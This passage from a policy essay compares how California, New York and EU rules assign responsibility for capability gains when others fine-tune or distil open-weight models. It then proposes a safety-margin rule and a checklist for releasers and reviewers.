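An earlier draft of SB 1047 moved responsibility to the modifier once the modification used 25% of the original model's training compute, close to the EU's later threshold of one-third. The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), used fixed amounts. A modifier counted as a developer if it fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million.

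The fixed line was 30% of the original compute for a base model that only just qualified, with 10^26 operations, and would have been 3% for one ten times larger. As base models grew, modifiers would therefore have reached the line with a smaller share of the original compute, whereas the EU's line stays at one-third. The distillation run calculated above would have been about 12,000 times too small to reach the fixed line.

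Below the threshold, the original developer kept its duties, which also applied to the model's descendants, or "covered model derivatives" in the bill's terms. The developer had to take reasonable care not to produce a model or derivative that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Its safety plan had to explain how its tests addressed later modifications. The developer couldn't release the model if the risk from either the model or its derivatives was unreasonable.

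SB 1047 made releasers responsible for small later capability gains, but only as far as reasonable care required. Its requirement that they be able to shut models down covered only the copies and derivatives they controlled.

However, the bill's clause on smaller fine-tuning runs was badly drafted. Read literally, it treated a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, which would have excluded almost every real descendant. The drafters probably didn't intend this, but a releaser's lawyers could have argued for the literal reading.

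Training a separate model on a covered model's outputs didn't make the new model a derivative. The covered model's developer still had some responsibility, because its safety plan had to address the possibility that others would use its model to create another covered model.

### California's current law

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, mainly requires disclosure and doesn't prohibit anyone from releasing a dangerous model. The largest developers must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks. They must also report the results of their risk assessments when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model.

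A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Under the text in the legal database Counsel Stack, that total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes it a frontier model.

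If a different company does the reinforcement learning, the total compute is the same, but that company has used only 2 × 10^25 operations itself. The law defines a frontier developer by the compute that "the person has used, or intends to use", which suggests that the company doesn't qualify, and then nobody does. But the law's instruction to count the original run suggests that the company inherits that compute along with the weights and becomes a frontier developer. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), which discusses identical wording in New York's law, advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether this brings them within that law's scope.

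The law does not set a point at which responsibility passes from a releaser to a modifier. A releaser that qualifies as a frontier developer remains one, whatever others do with its weights. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's own conduct will materially contribute to a disaster. That conduct includes deployment, which covers making a model available for others to modify. A large releaser that ignored foreseeable fine-tuning in its risk assessment would therefore be reading the law narrowly.

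SB 53 doesn't mention teacher models. If a modifier distils a frontier model into a small one, the law's definition of a frontier model counts the compute used to train the small model. A descendant trained with 3.5 × 10^24 operations in total therefore remains far below the threshold, however capable its teacher was.

### New York's short-lived distillation clause

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, treated teacher models differently. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) classed a model as a frontier model if its own training exceeded 10^26 operations and $100 million, or if its maker produced it by "applying knowledge distillation" to such a model at a compute cost of more than $5 million.

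The Act defined knowledge distillation as using a larger model, or its outputs, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities, so the clause didn't cover a student as large as its teacher or one that remained much weaker. The Act put its duties only on "large developers", who had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A small company whose only frontier model was one it had distilled for $6 million would have had none of these duties.

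The cost test would also have excluded the distillation run calculated above. The Act counted only the final training run. At the H100 speed used earlier and the $2 per GPU hour implied by DeepSeek's figures, 2.5 × 10^21 operations cost a little under $3,000, less than a thousandth of the Act's $5 million threshold.

Under the December text, when another human being inflicted the harm, the Act attributed it to the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence, and a different design, better security or safety measures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

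This is similar to the position defended above, that releasers should answer for gains they could foresee and reduce. But "probable" is a demanding standard. A releaser can be almost certain that somebody will distil a better teacher into its weights, yet think it improbable that anyone will use the result to kill a hundred people. The releaser would then escape responsibility under the clause, even if the danger was large enough to justify more care.

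The Act also required large developers to describe how they tested whether their model could be modified, or used to create another frontier model, in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. The requirement therefore covered a model's role as either the base or the teacher in a later capability gain. The Act barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

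None of this survived the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which repealed the whole article and replaced it. Hochul signed the act on 27 March 2026. Its definition of a frontier model includes the 10^26 threshold and California's wording on later training, but no clause on distillation. Cooley confirms that lawmakers removed that clause, along with the ban on deploying unreasonably risky models. The new definition of catastrophic risk also has no special rule for intervening people.

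When the amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, California and New York will treat distilled models in much the same way, counting only the student's compute. A bill pending in Congress addresses model extraction, the copying of a closed model's abilities through its outputs. It mainly concerns how a modifier gets a teacher's outputs, not who is responsible for the resulting model.

### Liability for defective software in the EU

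The AI Act sets companies' obligations but doesn't determine whom an injured person can sue. The European Commission says its guidelines don't apply to liability law, so a modifier that used 0.07% of the original model's compute can't rely on the one-third test in a claim for damages.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers must compensate people for death, injury and some damage to property and data caused by a product defect, even if the manufacturer was not careless. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then makes it available also becomes a manufacturer.

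If product safety rules set no threshold of their own, a modification is substantial when it meets two conditions. It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment didn't foresee, and it creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or increases the risk. The test sets no minimum amount of compute, so a distillation run that used little compute but raised a hazard score from 40 to 65 could qualify.

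The condition about foresight could benefit releasers who assess risks less carefully. If the releaser's risk assessment predicted that modifiers would use better teachers, the change may not count as substantial, and the modifier may not become a manufacturer. If the releaser never considered the possibility, the modifier is more likely to become one, and the releaser could then have a co-defendant. Courts may not let the releaser benefit from this, since failing to consider an obvious danger is also evidence that the original product was unsafe.

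Hacker and Holweg want the two regimes to match, so that a modifier who becomes a new provider under the AI Act also becomes a new manufacturer under the Directive. This would be simpler for companies, but under the Commission's present test it would excuse nearly all modifiers from manufacturer's liability. The match therefore makes sense only if the AI Act adopts a test that considers risk, as they propose.

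A manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market. This defence suits a releaser whose weights became dangerous only after somebody else trained them. It isn't available for defects caused by updates or modifications within the manufacturer's control, but a releaser has no control over what strangers do with downloaded weights. The injured person could reply that the defect was there from the start, because the released weights were too easy to make dangerous. Whether a model's potential for later gains counts as a defect is an open question.

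Many releasers may not need this defence, because the Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The exclusion would normally cover a university that publishes weights for research. A company that gives its weights away to attract customers to its paid services has a weaker claim to it, because supplying a product for free can still be a commercial activity. A modifier who sells a product built on excluded weights is liable as the manufacturer of that product, including for defects already in the weights.

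The Directive has no separate role for a teacher model. The teacher's owner could be liable if its own product was defective, but the answers it sold to a modifier aren't obviously a component of the descendant.

### Where each rule puts the later gain

| Rule | Who answers | What shifts responsibility to the modifier | Does a teacher count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, under the July 2025 guidelines | The original provider for its own model; unclear for modifications below the line | Compute above one-third of the original training | Its training doesn't; generating non-public answers can |
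| EU Product Liability Directive, for products marketed after 9 December 2026 | The manufacturer, unless the open-source exclusion applies | A substantial modification outside the manufacturer's control | Not separately |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | The original developer, including for derivatives | Fine-tuning with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, costing over $10 million | Only in its own developer's safety plan |
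| California SB 53 | The developer of a model trained with over 10^26 operations | No rule; later training adds to the total | No |
| New York RAISE Act, December 2025 text | Large developers | No compute line; intervening people could break the link to the harm | Yes, if the distilled model cost over $5 million |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended, from 1 January 2027 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | No |

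## Setting the margin a releaser must cover

None of these laws gives a figure for how far below a danger threshold a model has to score before its developer publishes it. A simple rule can supply one. The releaser publishes the weights only if

release-day score + charged share × cautious estimate of growth + measurement error ≤ threshold

The margin is the later capability growth counted against the releaser, plus the error. Attribution affects only the share of growth that is counted, and a bad estimate of the total growth or the error can do as much harm as a bad estimate of that share.

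### What each term means

The release-day score depends on how many attempts the model gets at each task, so the releaser has to set and report that number. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each of their professional-level hacking challenges to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching downloaded code for flaws can tolerate that many failures, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably can't.

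The charged share is the fraction of later capability gains that the releaser's margin covers. It is 0 if the releaser is responsible only for what the weights could do on release day, and 1 if the releaser is responsible for every later gain.

The growth estimate has to be cautious because an average can often be too low. In the invented example, the forecast of 15 points was an average that included a 60% chance of 25 points, so a margin of 15 points would be too small 60% of the time. To be safe 90% of the time, a releaser has to leave 25 points, and even 90% may be too low if the hazard is a pandemic.

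The measurement error covers both chance variation and techniques the releaser didn't think to try. Besides reinforcement learning, Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways of raising gpt-oss's hacking scores, such as having it propose several next steps and pick the best. None added more than four points, so a releaser who never tried them would have had to allow for about that much. Unlike chance, which can push a score either way, a missed technique always makes it too low. An error term based only on repeating the same test is therefore too small.

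### Forecasting teachers that don't exist yet

The release-day score already covers existing teachers, so the releaser has to estimate growth by extrapolating to later ones.

The trend in top benchmark scores gives some idea of how quickly teachers improve. On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, the best score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, to mid-2026. Later models scored higher on the same index than gpt-oss-120b, which scored 140.7.

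| Possible teacher | When gpt-oss came out, August 2025 | End of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Best model of any kind | o3-pro, 6.8 points ahead | Claude Fable 5, 21.8 points ahead |
| Best open model | Qwen3 Thinking, 4.1 points ahead | Kimi K3, 16.6 points ahead |

Within a year, the gap between gpt-oss and the best possible teacher roughly tripled, and the gap to the best open teacher, which nobody can restrict or withdraw, roughly quadrupled. These ratios are imprecise because Epoch AI's 90% interval for gpt-oss-120b runs from 135.9 to 143.5. But the improvement in teachers doesn't depend on that score, and the table's intervals for the 2025 teachers don't overlap with those for the 2026 teachers.

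Trends can also change. Epoch AI puts the rate for models without reasoning training at only 6 points a year. A releaser who extrapolated that rate from June 2024 would have expected the best score to rise by 12 points in two years, but it rose by 32, from 130.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5. A cautious forecast needs some allowance for another such change.

A point on a general index isn't a point on a hazard test, and the swap experiments found that a teacher's own score says little about how much its students learn. The releaser still needs to know how much hazard growth to expect as teachers improve. One way to find out is to replay the history of older models:

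1. Take an open model that is about two years old, and estimate its release-day score using only teachers and methods from before its release.
2. Train it on the best teachers that appeared six, twelve and twenty-four months later.
3. Record the growth at each interval.
4. Repeat this with several models, and base the forecast on the larger results.

The result may be too high for a new model that has already had extensive training, which is why Wallace and colleagues expected only targeted gains from gpt-oss. It may be too low if the next teacher suits the new model unusually well. Casper and colleagues list how to choose modifications for worst-case tests as an unsolved problem. They note that most research has looked at ordinary fine-tuning, with less attention to distillation, model merging and other methods.

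### Choosing the time horizon

Suppose we estimate from these trials that the hypothetical release will gain up to 10 points within six months, 20 within a year and 25 within two years. If the releaser has to cover all the growth, the model passes with 50 points on a six-month horizon, just passes with 60 on a one-year horizon and fails with 65 on a two-year horizon, so the choice of horizon alone can decide the result.

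A company that hosts its own model can use a short horizon, because it can test again later and change or withdraw the model. A releaser can't, so its horizon should last for as long as modifiers are likely to use the weights. Meta published Llama-3.1-8B in July 2024, and researchers still used it as a base in the large 2026 swap experiment with 11 teachers. Two years seems a reasonable minimum horizon for a model that might become popular.

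Better open models will often have replaced a releaser's own before the horizon ends, and the releaser may want to stop counting sooner for that reason. This is an argument about substitutes, so it should pass the test for substitutes below. Otherwise, every releaser could shorten its horizon by pointing to the next release.

### Results for the invented example

The invented model scores 40 on release day, its descendant scores 65, and the threshold is 60. Without the error term, the shares calculated earlier give these results.

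| Rule | Growth charged | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge all growth | 25 | 65 | Fails |
| Charge foreseeable growth | 15 | 55 | Passes |
| Charge the Shapley share | 7.5 | 47.5 | Passes |
| Charge the weights alone | 0 | 40 | Passes |

The model passes if the releaser is charged for up to 80% of the growth. Its pass is least secure when the charge covers only foreseeable growth, because the 15 points are an average. If "foreseeable" means what a competent forecaster would have thought quite likely, a 60% chance of 25 points surely qualifies. The releaser then has to leave a margin of 25 points, and the model fails.

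The substitute comparison needs a different test, which is whether the best descendant anyone can make scores above the threshold with the release and below it without. The release meets that test here, since its descendant reaches 65 and the substitute's reaches 55. Adding this 10-point gap to a release-day score would be meaningless, because it is the difference between two descendants.

Now suppose another developer publishes a newer substitute, whose descendant will reach 62 with the same teacher. The release now adds only 3 points, and the best descendant will cross the threshold even without the release, although neither the released model nor its own descendant has changed.

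#### Adding the measurement error

With an error of 3 points, the four totals become 68, 58, 50.5 and 43. None of the results changes, but the result under the foreseeable-growth rule now holds by only 2 points, and an error above 5 points would have reversed it. The largest share of growth at which the model passes falls from 80% to 68%.

The 3-point error matters more for the newer substitute. Its descendant scored 62, but the true score could be 59, in which case crossing the threshold of 60 would still depend on the release. A releaser who wants to rely on a substitute should therefore have to show that its descendant exceeds the threshold by more than the error, which here means scoring above 63. The original finding is safer because the first substitute's descendant stays below 60 even with 3 points added, and the release's descendant stays above 60 even with 3 points subtracted.

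The releaser also can't be confident about the 3-point difference between the two descendants. If each score has an independent error of 3 points, the difference has an error of √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points, so the release might add 7 points or be slightly weaker than the competing model.

### Shares that leave the total uncovered

Three of the four rules pass a release whose descendant crosses the threshold. They would also pass much more capable models. The next table shows the highest release-day score each rule allows with the 3-point error, and what the descendant would score if growth stayed at 25 points.

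| Rule | Highest release-day score allowed | Score of its descendant |
|---|---|---|
| Charge all growth | 32 | 57 |
| Charge foreseeable growth | 42 | 67 |
| Charge the Shapley share | 49.5 | 74.5 |
| Charge the weights alone | 57 | 82 |

The descendant stays below 60 only if the releaser's margin covers all 25 points of growth, which is the main difficulty in using attribution to set a margin. When two people share the blame for a car accident, each can pay half the damages and the victim gets the full amount. But if a releaser leaves 7.5 points for growth because that is its Shapley share, no one else can leave the other 17.5. The teacher's owner has no margin of its own to leave on this test. It can only help by making the teacher less useful to modifiers, and calculating its share can't force it to do so.

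On release day, the later teacher doesn't exist yet, and its future owner and the releaser may not know about each other. Each could correctly state its share of the capability gain, act on it in good faith and still leave a dangerous model in circulation.

#### The cost of charging everyone with everything

Counting all the growth against the releaser would solve this, but it would lower the allowed release-day score to 32, below the 35 of a substitute that anyone can already download. A model within that limit would add nothing on this test to what modifiers already have, and withholding a 40-point model would still leave them with a descendant of the substitute that scores 55. If a longer horizon raised the growth estimate to 45 points, the limit would fall to 12.

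Holding everyone responsible for the same growth can also lead them to guard against it twice. Suppose the releaser leaves a 25-point margin for later gains, and the teacher's owner independently prevents anyone from learning those 25 points from its model. The descendant never rises above the release-day score, so the releaser has unnecessarily withheld a stronger model that people could have used and researchers could have studied.

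The margin applies only to a hazard test, not to a model's other abilities, so it restricts releasers less than it might seem to. With the later teacher, the filtered version of the invented release would have reached only 45, or 48 after adding the error, which passes even when the releaser has to cover everything. A releaser that can selectively remove dangerous knowledge may therefore be able to publish a model that is strong in other respects.

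It is uncertain whether filtering training data can keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the AI company Thinking Machines' account of how it decides on releases, describes filtering as promising for biology, where much of the dangerous knowledge comes from particular documents. It also warns that a capable model might work out what the filter removed. Filtering seems less promising for hacking, which overlaps heavily with ordinary programming.

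### Ways to cover the whole gain

#### Planning for the total

One solution is to set the margin and the liability separately. Before release, the releaser sets the charged share to 1 and plans for all the growth it can reasonably forecast. If harm occurs anyway, a court or regulator can use shares to decide who pays. A releaser could then have to leave 25 points for growth but owe only 30% of the damages attributed to that growth, because its Shapley share is 7.5 of those 25 points.

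Releasers may object that this makes them give up useful models because of what other people will do. They have a point, but the alternative is to base an irreversible decision on precautions that nobody has promised to take. The duty also covers only growth within a stated horizon, at a stated level of caution, so a releaser doesn't have to guard against every teacher that anyone will ever build.

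#### Commitments from teachers' owners

A releaser could plan for less growth if the owners of strong teachers committed to preventing distillation. After allowing for the 3-point error, the invented release has room for 60 − 40 − 3 = 17 points of growth. The owners would have to reduce the expected growth of 25 points by 8, or about a third. Hiding the teacher's reasoning might achieve that, though the releaser would want test results as well as a promise.

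The weakness of this approach is that it has to cover every strong teacher, including future ones. Modifiers can always use an open teacher. In July 2026, Kimi K3 was about 5 points behind the best closed model on Epoch AI's index, which is a little over four months of progress at 14 points a year. Even if every closed developer kept its commitment perfectly, modifiers would have to wait only about that long for an equally strong open teacher. These commitments can therefore delay the forecast growth by a few months but can't prevent it.

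#### Delaying the release

By waiting, a releaser can measure part of what it would otherwise have to forecast. If the releaser had held back the invented model until the new teacher appeared, it could have trained the weights on that teacher and measured 65. The release-day score would then have been 65, and the model would have failed under every rule in the table, including the one that counts only the weights' contribution. If the teacher had added nothing, the score would still have been 40, and the releaser could have published the model with better evidence.

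A releaser who waits still has to forecast, because another teacher will follow. Waiting helps most when something else improves in the meantime. For example, if software companies fix the flaws that a model can exploit, the same score may become less dangerous and the threshold can rise.

People can still use the model while the release of its weights is delayed. Thinking Machines describes stages that start with access for a small group through the company's servers, followed by monitored access for everyone and possibly open weights. A hosted fine-tuning service can come in between. Customers train the model on their own data while the company keeps the weights, watches for misuse and can cut off access. This stage could be especially useful for setting a margin, since the releaser can see how much customers improve the model before deciding whether to publish the weights.

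Casper and colleagues also discuss letting users run part of the model on their own machines while the developer keeps the remaining layers on its servers. But attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers, and nobody knows how difficult that would be for a large model. The constant communication between the two parts also slows the model.

A releaser should plan for the total by default. It can then lower the growth estimate to account for commitments, but only by the amount it can verify. A delay makes sense when the total is within a few points of the threshold. The case is different if a substitute is already clearly over the threshold, because holding back can't prevent a crossing that will happen anyway. Even then, the releaser should compare its model with what was available on a fixed date, or it will repeat the problem of the ten small steps.

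### Safety margins in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice* (2025) comes closer to this rule than any of the laws do. Companies that sign it must include a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The margin must allow for three kinds of uncertainty, which correspond closely to parts of the rule.

| What the Code's margin must allow for | Example in the Code | Corresponding part of the rule |
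|---|---|---|
| Changes in the source of the risk | Capability improvements after the assessment | Growth |
| Limits of the assessment | Tests that didn't get the best out of the model, or the past accuracy of similar assessments | Measurement error |
| Safeguards that stop working | People circumventing or disabling them | A release-day score measured without refusals |

The Code has no equivalent of the charged share. Signatories have to allow for later improvements without first dividing them among the people who cause them, which supports planning for the total gain. The Code doesn't explicitly count improvements made by outsiders, but it does require signatories to consider how they release a model when they choose safeguards, and those safeguards have to withstand fine-tuning attacks. It would be odd to leave outsiders' improvements out of an open model's margin, since they are the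 most predictable source of later gains.

The main gap is the size of the margin, which only has to be "appropriate". Signatories also choose their own thresholds, although CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that fixing them in advance stops signatories from adjusting their risk tolerance just before a release.

#### Provisions on changes after release

The Code requires signatories to describe the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for going ahead would no longer hold. The releaser of the invented model might write that its decision assumes no teacher will add more than 17 points within two years. If such a condition occurs, or if further training materially changes the model's capabilities, the signatory must update its report to the EU's AI Office. It must also normally send an update at least every six months if the model is among its most capable.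 When it reviews its safety framework each year, it must look 12 months ahead.

These provisions work much better for hosted models. The Code's list of responses to an unacceptable risk includes withdrawing or recalling the model, which isn't realistic for released weights. A reviewer can make more use of the requirement to act before going ahead if it is reasonably foreseeable that the risks will "soon" become unacceptable. The Code doesn't define "soon", so a releaser could read it as a few months.

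The Code also lets a signatory skip some of the work, including outside evaluation, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks are acceptable. The new model must score no higher than the reference, apart from a negligible error or a minor increase that adds no material risk. If the reference later loses its status, perhaps because a new teacher has made its descendants dangerous, the signatory has six months to find another reference or do the full assessment. That is too late for weights that people downloaded months ago, so a releaser that relies on a reference model should first forecast how both models' capabilities will grow.

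The Code's safety commitments, including the margin, apply only to signatories whose models pose systemic risk. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who led the drafting say they assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. Many developers who release models useful for further training would be outside that group.

### What developers' own frameworks provide

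Developers' published policies cover later gains in less detail. Thinking Machines gives one of the fuller accounts. Before publishing the weights of Inkling and Inkling-Small in July 2026, the company ran internal tests and had four outside organisations examine the models. It also fine-tuned versions that complied with harmful requests. It concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that from existing open models.

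The fine-tuning the company describes removed refusals. It didn't try to add capability with specialised data or a stronger teacher, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, so it may have understated the release-day score. The company also describes no allowance for later teachers. Its conclusion may well be right, since the two models scored 148.7 and 150.2 on Epoch AI's index when the open model GLM-5.2 had already reached 152.0. But comparing them with existing models leaves no margin for later gains once someone trains all of them on a better teacher. The company acknowledges that it hasn't settled how uncertainty should affect a move from one stage to the next, and plans to publish more detailed criteria.

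OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* allows risk assessment to continue after deployment and to draw on monitoring of released models. For an open model, this can improve later release decisions but can't undo a release. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* credits OpenAI with strong external testing, but recommends that the company make its thresholds measurable and externally enforceable and remove its leaders' power to override its safety advisers. Both changes would matter here, because a margin is of little use if the threshold can't be measured or if someone can disregard the result.

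Developers who want to write a better policy can start from a sample framework by the evaluation group METR (2025), which anyone can copy. It is based mainly on the EU's Code and has sections on deciding whether a risk is acceptable and on estimating when future models will reach higher risk tiers.

A good policy at one company has limited effect if others don't adopt it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) observes that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* similarly criticizes decisions that depend on a company's internal framework and a changing target, without outside oversight. Until there is a common standard, a written record at least lets outsiders compare releasers' reasoning.

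### A checklist for releasers and reviewers

The releaser should complete this record before it publishes the weights, and date each entry.

| What the releaser writes down | Signs of a comparison chosen to give a small margin |
|---|---|
| The hazard test, the threshold and the date it fixed them | It set or changed the threshold after seeing the results |
| The release-day score, with the teachers, training, tools and number of attempts behind it | The tested model still refused requests, or the fine-tuning only removed refusals |
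| The time horizon and the reason for it | The horizon ends just before the forecast growth would use up the margin |
| The growth forecast as a range, with its method and the accuracy of earlier forecasts | An average appears as the cautious estimate, or the forecast assumes that teachers stop improving |
| The charged share and the counterfactual behind it | The releaser used a different counterfactual for its previous model and doesn't explain the change |
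| Who will cover any growth that it doesn't cover itself, and the evidence that they will | The shares add up to 100%, but nobody else has agreed to do anything |
| The substitutes it considered, their scores after equal treatment and the date of the baseline | It fine-tuned the substitute but not its own model, or the baseline moves with every release |
| The measurement error for every score | The error counts in the releaser's favour but never against it |
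| The conditions that would undermine the decision, and its planned response | Nobody is watching for those conditions, or the plan is to withdraw the weights |

*How far behind are open models?* presents evidence that open models look stronger on public questions than on private ones, so reviewers should also check that the releaser tested its substitutes on private questions.

A reviewer should check the entries together as well as separately. Suppose the releaser of the invented model reports the 34 points it scored before fine-tuning, forecasts 15 points of growth, counts only 30% of that growth and leaves out the error. The total is 38.5, far below the threshold of 60. Correcting only one of these choices never raises the total above 49, but correcting all four raises it to 40 + 25 + 3 = 68. The reviewer should therefore calculate the total at least twice, once with the releaser's choices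 and once with the most cautious defensible value for every term, and ask the releaser to justify the difference.
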